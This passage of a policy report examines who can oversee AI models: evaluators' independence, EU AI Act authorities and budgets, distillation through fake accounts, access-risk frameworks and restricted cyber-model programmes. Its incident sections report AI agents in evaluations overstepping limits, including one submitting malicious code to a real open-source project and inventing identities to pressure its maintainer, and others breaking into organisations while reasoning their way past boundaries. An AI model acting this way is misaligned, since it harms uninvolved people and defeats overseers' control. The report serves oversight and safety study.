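The study treats a grant as the evaluator's own resource because the evaluator controls the money for the funded period and no technology provider can take it away. It treats free computing or model credits as only partly the evaluator's own because the provider can withdraw them. The provider may also be the company being tested. For example, African researchers who built the Uhura benchmark tested OpenAI's models with free credits from OpenAI, and several of their co-authors worked at the company.

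The distinction makes sense for a single project but is less convincing over several years. Sunbird's study used about 20 hours of high-end computing, funded by a Hewlett Foundation grant, and further work depends on another grant. All 12 projects relied on temporary resources. A foundation can decline to renew a grant because it disliked the findings, though it usually has less at stake in them than the model's developer.

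The coding is also somewhat inconsistent. Lelapa AI, a South African company, was coded as having partial control of its infrastructure although it used free Microsoft computing. Uhura and two other benchmark projects that relied heavily on computing credits were coded as having no control. Lelapa could fall back on venture funding, which may explain the difference. All four projects had partial independence, so this coding choice doesn't change the main finding.

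The same budget also pays for less testing in some countries and languages. Cloud providers charge in US dollars, so a research budget covers less computing when the local currency falls. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that speakers of languages with little training data pay more for the same amount of useful output. A grant that covers a thorough English test may therefore not cover the same test in Kiswahili.

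### Ten institutes in three joint tests

To find out whether Kenya's position just reflected a lack of money, the researchers also coded the roles of all ten network members from the reports of three joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a test of languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and the test of agents in July 2025. The United States missed the last one, which left 29 records. For each, the researchers noted who designed the test, who ran models, how the institute got access, how well the scoring worked in its language and what credit its staff received.

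| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led and ran models | Singapore, United Kingdom, United States | Singapore, United Kingdom, Japan | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Ran models without leading | Not documented | Australia | Australia, France, South Korea, EU AI Office |
| Took part with no recorded model runs | Not documented | Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, EU AI Office, United States | Canada, Japan, Kenya |

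The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. In July, four institutes added new parts to the test without leading it, and Kenya was the only one of them with no recorded model runs. National income does not fully explain the rest of the pattern, since Canada has no recorded model runs either, and Japan ran tests in February but not in July. Singapore, one of the two most powerful members, is a small state. But Canada could probably afford to run its own tests, so it may leave them to other institutes for convenience, while Kenya may depend on those institutes.

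In the July test, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan reviewers could recognise a wrong score in Kiswahili, but their institute did not control the scoring tools. No Indian institute took part in the test.

### What published documents leave out

This coding relies entirely on public documents. A report may describe the lead institutes' work in more detail than that of the others, so an institute with no reported role may still have had one. The pilot report names only the pilot's three leaders, which leaves seven of the 29 records with no known role. Public documents also cannot show whether an institute chose not to run models or had no opportunity to, and the private terms of access agreements remain unknown. Adan and colleagues plan to interview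 participants, which could answer some of these questions.

The 12 projects are those that left a public record, not a representative sample. Two of them are Kenya's parts in the joint tests, so the two sets of evidence overlap. Two of the study's co-authors work at the University of the Witwatersrand, which helped to run SAfriSenti, one of the two projects with high independence. The study is good evidence of how these projects and exercises divided the work, but weaker evidence of why they divided it that way.

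### What the AI Act asks of each state

Regulators in the EU have a legal right to inspect AI systems, which the joint tests did not give Kenya. Under the AI Act, each member state must have at least one authority of each of two kinds:

- A **notifying authority** approves and monitors the independent bodies that check certain high-risk systems before they go on sale.
- A **market surveillance authority** checks systems already on the market. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, it can demand documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties. It must also accept complaints from any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a violation.

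States must also name the authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. All 27 have done so, according to a tracker by the Future of Life Institute.

Article 70 of the Act requires states to give their notifying and market surveillance authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources, and the infrastructure to do their work. It sets no minimum budget or number of staff. States had to report on these resources to the Commission by 2 August 2025.

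A small state can save money by giving one office several regulatory roles. In Cyprus, the Commissioner of Communications is the notifying authority, the market surveillance authority and the single point of contact for the public and other governments. The drawback is that the office may have to investigate a product that passed a check by a body it had approved. Slovenia, with about two million people, instead named five notifying authorities.

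### Large states were late too

EU member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. A week earlier, 13 of the 27 had announced nothing, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* The study attributes the delays to reported trouble dividing powers between agencies in France, a bill still before parliament in Luxembourg and early elections in Germany, not to a shortage of money or experts.

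Marcelin (2026) reported in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight states: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. Three of these contact points still needed final approval, and the list had none for Germany, France or Poland.

On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had named both kinds of authority, 12 that had done part of this work and six that had named none. The table breaks these results down by population.

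| | Both authorities named | Partly done | None named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 states with fewer than 10 million people | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 12 larger states | 1 | 9 | 2 |

Small states were more likely than large ones to have named both authorities, though they also made up four of the six states that had not started. Italy was the only large state with both in place. Naming an authority takes a law or a decree but little money, so these figures do not measure an authority's ability to examine an AI system.

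The evidence since June is less clear. That month, a committee of Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, recommended adopting the German law. Luxembourg's bill was still pending on 10 July, when the country's Council of State, which reviews draft laws, gave its opinion (Conseil d’État (2026)). In August, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had still not named a national supervisor, although the June tracker lists three Danish authorities under a 2025 law. Both accounts could be right if the 2025 law does not cover the duties that began in August 2026.

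*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) maps 72 bodies in 30 European countries, and Bulgaria is the only EU member it names as having no defined system. But the map includes authorities that were not yet on the Commission's lists, so it does not show that every other state was ready.

The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk AI, which gives states that are behind schedule more time to prepare. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments only gave Brussels more time and changed little of substance. The delay helps a small authority only if its government pays for staff in the meantime.

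### Staff and money

Germany's plans show what a large state expects to spend on AI oversight. The government's bill gave the Federal Network Agency, the country's main market surveillance authority for AI, 33.2 posts (Bundestag). The agency's work would cost €6.2 million a year, with €3.7 million for staff, €1.1 million for materials and €1.4 million for overheads. In June 2026 the parliamentary committee added two posts, about €373,000 a year and €4 million in one-off spending between 2027 and 2030. Even Germany had scaled back its plans by about two-thirds, from an earlier draft with 99.7 posts and a budget of about €17 million a year.

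Comparable figures for the smallest states are hard to find. Many states gave the work to existing authorities, whose general budgets would not show how much goes to AI. Population allows a rough comparison. Germany has about 150 times as many people as Malta, so a Maltese authority with the same staff and funding per inhabitant as the German agency would have a quarter of one post and about €44,000 a year. If it employed five people instead, Malta would have about 21 times as many AI regulators per inhabitant as the German agency.

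Some of a regulator's work, such as answering complaints, shrinks with the size of the country, but examining a hiring system takes the same skills in Malta as in Germany. Either country's regulator may need a lawyer, someone who understands machine learning and someone who can keep source code secure. These staff are a fixed cost for the regulator, much as a quality management system is for a small developer.

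### Sharing experts, tests and software

EU member states already share the most difficult part of this work. The European Commission's AI Office alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so Malta doesn't need staff who can test OpenAI's latest model. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can advise national authorities on request. The panel must include at least one person from each member state, with the aim of giving every state equal access to expertise.

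States can save a great deal by sharing a testing platform. Suppose, with invented figures, that a secure platform costs €1 million to set up and €50,000 to adapt to each country. Twenty states would spend €21 million if each built its own, but €2 million, or €100,000 each, if they shared one.

A small state that relies on a shared body gives up control over what is tested and when. Maltese officials who suspect a problem in a general-purpose model cannot enforce the rules on its developer themselves. Malta has one representative on the AI Board, alongside the other member states, but the Board only advises and coordinates. The Commission's original proposal for the 2026 amendments would have moved more work to Brussels, including supervision of some products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. That would have reduced national authorities' costs but left them fewer decisions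 to make.

The arrangement also depends on how well the central office works. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before it gained the power to demand access to models in August. That is about as many as the German agency planned for its national duties. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* article that put the AI safety unit at about 40 people by late September. The same article described OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face as a murky area for enforcement, because the Act generally exempts tests before a model's release.

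The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from researchers, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories warn that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Without that capacity, a small state that relies on the AI Office is indirectly relying on developers' own declarations.

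The UK's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, a program for building and running tests of AI models. A regulator can use it and change its code without joining an exercise or asking the UK's permission. The regulator avoids the cost of writing the program but must still pay for computing, access to models and people to check the answers. If it also adopts someone else's automated scoring, it must check that the scoring works in the local language.

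Adan and colleagues propose ways for joint tests to leave participants with more control:

1. Each participant leads at least one group of tasks, including the scoring.
2. Each participant gets computing and model access directly, not only through the lead institute.
3. The terms of access are in writing and last several years.
4. The organisers check automated scoring separately in each language.
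5. Participants may publish on their own and keep using the data and tools they helped to build.

Most of these conditions would cost little. Direct computing and model access is the expensive one, and the one that raises security concerns.

### The case against duplicate national tests

If ten regulators run the same test on the same model, nine of them spend money to learn little that is new, and the developer may have to answer the same questions ten times. The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* warns that the EU's decentralised system may lead to fragmented regulation. Its count is far higher than the 41 authorities on Cabas Arráiz's map, so the two must define an authority differently. But even 41 authorities could interpret the same rule in several ways.

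Giving more regulators sensitive access also creates more places from which it can leak. If each national authority carried the hypothetical 1% risk per user from the earlier example, 27 of them would have a 24% chance of at least one leak. A single central office could also afford better protection than a small authority with five staff.

This is a strong argument against giving every state a copy of a dangerous model, or its own access to the cyber models that developers share with only a few governments. It is weaker for most work under the AI Act, because national authorities mainly examine products such as hiring systems, where a leak of source code could hurt a company but would rarely endanger the public.

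Some repeated testing is useful, because a second team can catch the first team's mistakes and a test in another language may find different failures. The EU AI Act already gives states a way to avoid unnecessary repetition. Authorities must tell one another about the measures they take and the risks they find, and they can propose joint investigations with the Commission. An Estonian regulator could accept a German finding about a product's general accuracy and spend its own money on testing how the product performs in Estonian.

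States could keep each of the most dangerous models in one secure facility and let small regulators send tests through a controlled interface, like the one Casper and colleagues describe for auditors. A Kenyan team could then choose its own questions, rerun them when the model changed, and publish the results after they were checked for details that would help an attacker. The host would control the connection, so the team would need a written right to use it for several years.

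## Fake accounts, copied models and testing accidents: what loose access has cost

The case for keeping small overseers away from powerful models depends on how much harm loose access has done. Since late 2025, developers and governments have accused competitors of using fake accounts to copy models, and have accused criminals and state-backed hackers of misusing commercial models. AI agents have also attacked real organisations during tests by outside evaluators.

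### Copying through fake accounts

Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but their terms forbid competitors from distilling those models. The table shows the largest public accusations of prohibited distillation made in 2026. It draws on Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) and ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes another outlet's report.

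| Month | Accuser | Accused | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | About 24,000 fraudulent accounts, over 16 million exchanges |
| June | Anthropic | People linked to Alibaba | About 25,000 fake accounts, over 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days |
| September | Three US security agencies | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | Billions of tokens since at least late 2024 |
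| September | Anthropic | Seven Chinese developers | 151 million exchanges in one Alibaba operation |

In Anthropic's February claim, MiniMax accounted for about 80% of the exchanges and DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, for less than 1%. Anthropic attributed the accounts by comparing network addresses and account data, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the claim. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a statement to a US House committee the same month, according to Just Security.

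Anthropic has a commercial interest in these claims because the accused companies compete with it. It also supports US limits on chip exports to China, and argued in its February post that the copying strengthens the case for them. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. The US agencies' advisory supports the claims, though the agencies want to protect American technological leadership and probably relied partly on the companies' own records. Together, the accusations are good evidence of large-scale copying, but much weaker evidence of how much it helped the copiers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure the copying's role in China's wider AI industry.

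Stricter identity checks would not stop every competitor. In July, OpenAI and Google confirmed that they sold AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. US export rules allowed these sales, but Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

Limiting each account's use would not help much either. In the June case, the average fake account had about 1,150 exchanges in 45 days, or about 26 a day. A student who sent a model 3,000 test questions in one afternoon would look far more suspicious, and a low limit would hurt that student more than the copier. Developers therefore have to look for patterns across many accounts.

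### Criminals and state-backed hackers

Developers have also reported customers who used their models to attack others. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in attacks that may have affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. In November 2025, its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a group that had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few. Anthropic attributed that campaign to the Chinese state with high confidence.

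These reports embarrass the company that publishes them, which makes them more believable. But they also advertise the model's capabilities, and Anthropic argued in the November report that defenders need the same abilities. Outsiders cannot easily check the attribution, because Anthropic holds the records and did not name the victims.

The attackers were customers, not overseers, but the hackers in the November case pretended to be a security firm doing legitimate tests. This makes work harder for real testers, whose requests already resemble misuse.

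### The RUSI framework

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, has tried to identify the dangers that each kind of outside access creates. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes seven categories of risk. The table gives the paper's example of each and adds who had the access.

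| Risk | What happens | Example | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy of the model | DeepSeek's alleged copying of OpenAI's models | A competitor, through the paid interface |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough to build a similar model | Alleged theft of Google's trade secrets | An employee |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model or removes its safeguards | WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals | Anyone, since it used an open model |
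| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets past the safeguards without changing the model | A flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that could leak private data | Outside researchers, who discovered the flaw |
| Accidental exposure | A mistake reveals sensitive material | The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model | Researchers approved by Meta |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals a login | Theft of access tokens for a sales chatbot | A software supplier |
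| Access persistence | Access continues after it should have ended | An unprotected folder about the training of Anthropic's models | A contractor |

The framework treats "weaponisation", the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible result of the other risks.

The paper's summary lists six types of access, but the matrix has eight: queries to the model, reading its internals, changing its internals, its configuration, training data, evaluation results, connected tools and computing infrastructure. Each cell rates a type of access against a risk. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps significantly, and "low" that it helps only indirectly. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous type of access, and queries and evaluation results the least dangerous.

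### One cell, and what a five-person NGO could afford

The cell for queries and model theft is rated medium because someone who sends enough queries can train another model on the answers, which is called distillation. The framework lists technical, procedural and contractual controls against model theft. The table uses invented prices to estimate what these controls would cost a five-person NGO with a budget of $500,000 a year.

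| Control | Responsible | Cost to the NGO |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked answers, secure computing environments, blocks on exporting data | Developer | $0 |
| Access limited to the agreed evaluation | Both | $0, but some tests may become impossible |
| Logging and review of sessions | Both | $10,000 in staff time |
| Rules for storing and sending transcripts | Both | $5,000 |
| Security screening of five people | Both | $2,500 |
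| Contract on intellectual property and destruction of data | Both | $10,000 in legal fees |

The total is $27,500, or 5.5% of the budget, so the NGO could afford every control for this cell. A standard contract would reduce the legal fees. Destroying the data could be a more serious problem, because nobody could check the NGO's findings later.

Other parts of the matrix are harder on small groups. To prevent stolen logins, the framework recommends that evaluators undergo a compulsory security assessment before they get access. If that cost $50,000, the NGO's total cost would rise to 15.5% of its budget. But the framework also recommends safe-harbour terms for good-faith research, which would reduce a small evaluator's legal risk.

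The ratings are judgements. The paper drew on 39 experts, including staff of leading AI developers, rather than on counts of incidents, and Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. They also say that their examples need not involve outside evaluation. The matrix is therefore useful as a checklist for an access agreement, but it cannot show how likely a small evaluator is to cause a leak.

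### The UK institute's test in July 2026

Evaluators can also cause harm by accident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested how well seven models could hack, running them a total of 122 times on simulated networks. It gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure their full abilities.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no real-world harm, but said in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

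The activity began on 25 July, but the institute's general security monitoring did not raise an alarm until 28 July. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, included unauthorised actions.

The institute's own choices contributed. Errors in some instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond the exercise, and nobody had told it to leave real people alone. But it also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so fixing those errors would not have been enough. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that a test environment has to prevent harm even when a model misbehaves, and UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) treats better-behaved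 models as only one of several protections.

The institute is a well-funded state body with its own security team, but that did not prevent the incident. Willison was most surprised that it had run the agents without any network restrictions. It already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations, which suggests that it had the means to restrict the agents but misjudged the risk.

Repairs took about two months. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that several teams worked on them, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and that most testing resumed around the start of October. A five-person NGO that stopped work for two months would lose a sixth of its year and would have no spare team to make the repairs.

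### Accidents at a commercial evaluator

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had been able to contact had not noticed the access.

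All six runs involved a test environment from Irregular, a cybersecurity evaluation company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic first described the accidents mainly as operational failures. In a later assessment, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The company stood to benefit from the milder explanation, but made the correction itself.

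Anthropic found unauthorised access in about one run in 23,500, while the UK institute found unauthorised actions in about one in 12. The two groups of tests differed in many ways, so the figures don't show which evaluator was more careful. But they suggest that the risk depends heavily on how an evaluator sets up a test, which a small evaluator can control as well as a large one.

### Anthropic's new conditions for testers

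Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists them:

1. Run the test in a hardened sandbox, by default with no internet access, and check the settings before every evaluation.
2. Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox first, under close human supervision.
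3. Confirm that the model can solve the task by permitted means.
4. State in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed.
5. Monitor the model continuously, and end the run if it goes beyond those limits.

The third and fourth practices require little more than a small team's working time. Monitoring is harder, because the runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least four full-time staff (168 hours a week divided by 40). An automated monitor that can stop a run by itself removes most of the need for these staff, but someone has to build and test it.

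A five-person NGO could probably meet these conditions if it used a sandbox and monitor that a developer or state body had already prepared. Building its own would take up much of its staff's time before any testing began. The conditions do not apply to people who test public products with the safeguards on, so most academic auditors would have no added costs.

### Open weights

Most conditions on access don't apply to open-weight models. An overseer can download one without asking permission, and the developer cannot suspend an account or quietly change the model during a study. The overseer also gets white-box access and can rerun a test years later. This is why some researchers who feared suspension turned to Meta's Llama, and why open models suit public defenders who must keep evidence in the office.

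The overseer still needs a computer that can run the model. The memory required is roughly

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 24 billion parameters compressed to half a byte each needs 12 gigabytes of memory and can run on a good laptop. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each needs 1,000 gigabytes, or 13 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes each. Few NGOs own that much equipment, though they can rent it for a few hours.

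Open models are also not the ones that most need outside scrutiny. An auditor who finds a flaw in one cannot assume that ChatGPT shares it. But methods developed on open models should often work on closed ones, because the best open models, which are Chinese, are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025.

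The lag may partly depend on the copying that developers of closed models complain about. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax all publish open-weight models, and the US agencies say that distillation greatly shortened the time Chinese companies needed to develop theirs. If American developers stopped the distillation, small overseers might have to work with weaker free models.

If a developer discovers a dangerous ability in an open-weight model after release, it can publish a safer version but cannot recall the copies people already have. Users can also remove the model's safeguards by retraining it, and no company sees what they do with it afterwards. Developers' reports of misuse therefore mostly concern closed models, and the lack of similar reports about open ones is not evidence that they are safer.

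The danger of an open model depends on what it adds to the tools attackers already have. For biology, the best direct evidence is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomized trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work with help from AI models or with the internet alone. About 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

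These percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though not significantly. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is reassuring about novices using models from mid-2025, but much less so about today's open models. If these are only some months behind the best closed models, they are probably stronger than anything the novices used. The trial also did not test experts, who might benefit more from the same help, or cyberattacks, which require no laboratory skills.

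For most models, openness greatly helps small overseers, and there is little evidence that it adds harm. A model that can substantially help someone make a weapon is different, because a mistake would be permanent. Developers could test for such abilities before release and offer the riskiest models only through a controlled interface. Small overseers would lose some independence, but only for a few models.

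### How many abuses came through small overseers

None of these reports traces an abuse to a university auditor, charity or public defender doing its own oversight work. The LLaMA leak comes closest, because Meta had given the weights to approved researchers, but Hurel and colleagues blame inadequate protections and do not identify who leaked the weights. The Cambridge Analytica data came from an academic who had obtained it as an app developer. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reported a suspected intrusion through one of Anthropic's suppliers.

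Few small overseers have ever had deep access, so this record doesn't prove that they are safe. As a statistical rule of thumb, if nothing has gone wrong in n independent cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If 30 small groups had used sensitive access without an accident, the rate could still be about 10%. Nobody has published the number of groups, so even this rough limit can't be calculated.

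It is easier to say which conditions would have prevented the known cases.

| Case | Condition that would probably have helped | Burden on a small overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying through fake accounts | Identity checks and detection of linked accounts | Low with a university's support, higher for independent or foreign researchers |
| Hacking by customers | Monitoring of use and quick suspension | No fee, but a risk of wrongful suspension |
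| LLaMA leak | A controlled interface in place of a copy | Low if the developer provides it |
| UK institute's test | Restricted internet access and live monitoring | High if built alone, moderate if shared |
| Accidents with Irregular's tests | A check that the internet connection is closed | A few hours' work |

Most of these conditions concern the test environment or how the developer provides access, and none requires an evaluator to be large, rich or well known.

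Identity checks are the condition most likely to affect honest small users. Anthropic says that the people who set up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its routes for educational users, security researchers and startups, and it has tightened verification for all three. These routes exist for people who cannot negotiate their own contracts, so real students and researchers now face stricter checks because of the fraud. Anthropic has not said how many of the fake accounts used each route. Publishing those numbers would take little effort and would show whether the stricter checks on researchers are in proportion to the problem.

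## Restricted cyber models: Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber

Anthropic dealt with fraudulent customers by checking users more strictly, but for its strongest hacking model it went further and chose the users itself. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave access to organisations that build or run important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and did not sell the model to the public. OpenAI took applications for its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which offers security workers models that refuse fewer of their requests.

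### Who got access in spring 2026

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners: ten large US companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, which would be about $2 million each if the first 50 or so organisations shared them equally. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

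Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, a hypothetical scan using 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens would cost $3,750. Many small organisations could afford that, but they could not buy access unless Anthropic selected them first.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners could affect more than 100 million people. By that standard, a regional hospital would normally benefit only through its software suppliers.

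Nobody has published membership figures by country or type of organisation. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *Glasswing widens* repeats press reports that the new members included NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and organisations in 14 countries. That list included India but no African or Latin American country.

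OpenAI admitted more people but limited its most permissive models to a small group. Botcrawl reported that OpenAI aimed in April to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In May, OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders such as Cisco and Intel, while other approved users got the ordinary GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals.

### Who stayed outside

disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin for security researchers, listed independent researchers, mid-sized software vendors and many open-source maintainers among those without Mythos. Most hospitals, utilities, NGOs and governments were in the same position. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, was not among the named launch partners.

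An executive order of 2 June required CISA to widen access to advanced models for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Anthropic also offered US state, local and tribal governments up to $15 million in credits for its Claude models, with up to $100,000 for each smaller government, according to Hoodline (2026). If each recipient got $100,000, the credits would cover 150 governments.

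Even members could lose access suddenly. The US order that took Fable 5 offline on 12 June also covered Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. A foreign government that relied on either model for its defence had no say in that decision.

The selection may also raise a competition problem. *Policy Pulse* summarises an argument from the website ProMarket that the group's exclusion of non-members could break US antitrust law. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that favours wide access, answers a related objection to information sharing by pointing out that US regulators have long allowed companies to share technical security information, but this does not address the exclusion of non-members.

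### Eligibility and checks in late 2026

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams fewer refusals on weaker models. OpenAI had already renamed its programme Daybreak. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and a guide from OpenAI.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main checks | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
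| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan | Photo ID or business registration, secure logins | Analysing malware, confirming flaws, responding to attacks |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Also background checks, controlled devices and proof of testing experience | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Also a detailed review with the US government | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
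| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Identity, risk and intended use | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | As for Blue, with separate approval for the strongest cyber model | Advanced authorised tests and research on flaws |

Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access. Neither company's guide lists a fee for joining, and users pay for the model as usual. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has made the wait for Red Team Access longer.

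A small NGO could get Defense Access, and Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that hospitals and municipal utilities of any size can apply. Red Team Access is harder to get. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with certificates in offensive security, and show evidence of recent work. If training and exams cost a hypothetical $5,000 per tester, the certificates would take 2% of a $500,000 budget, but a new group would still have to wait until it had been registered for a year.

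The tiers differ greatly in how much the safeguards block. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 trials of multi-stage cyberattacks. The safeguards blocked all 50 trials for ordinary users, 46 for Defense Access, and none for Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 trials, the same number as with no safeguards.

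Both companies reserve the permissive tiers for organisations, so individuals cannot measure what these models could do for an attacker. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards even for approved Blue users. A university can apply to Anthropic as an organisation, but companies with established security programmes can provide the evidence required for Red Team Access more easily than a research group can.

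### The case for a head start

Anthropic justified the delay by arguing that AI had made flaws much easier to find but not much easier to fix. If everyone got the model at once, attackers could exploit flaws while programmers were still checking reports. Early access would let defenders fix some of those flaws first. Ireland's national cybersecurity centre called the limited release responsible.

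The size of the head start for any one flaw is

time to spare = L − (v + p + u)

Here L is the time until attackers get a comparable model, v the time to verify and report the flaw, p the time to write a patch and u the time until users install it. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so this table sets L at 26 weeks. Anthropic also reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. The other figures in the table are invented.

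| | Large firm fixing its own product | Hospital using a volunteer-run component |
|---|---|---|
| Verify and report (v) | 1 week | 12 weeks |
| Write a patch (p) | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Install it (u) | 1 week | 16 weeks |
| Time to spare | 22 weeks | 4 weeks too late |

Finding more flaws does not shorten any of these steps, and it can lengthen the first one by adding to the queue.

Publishing a patch also puts anyone slow to install it at risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers found hackers are getting better at this by using AI. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, puts the typical gap between disclosure and the first confirmed attack at 80 days, down from 120 a year earlier. Giving software makers a head start can therefore leave hospitals with less time to install patches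 than before.

### Flaws found and fixed

The best evidence for the head start comes from companies that scanned their own products. According to Anthropic's first update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

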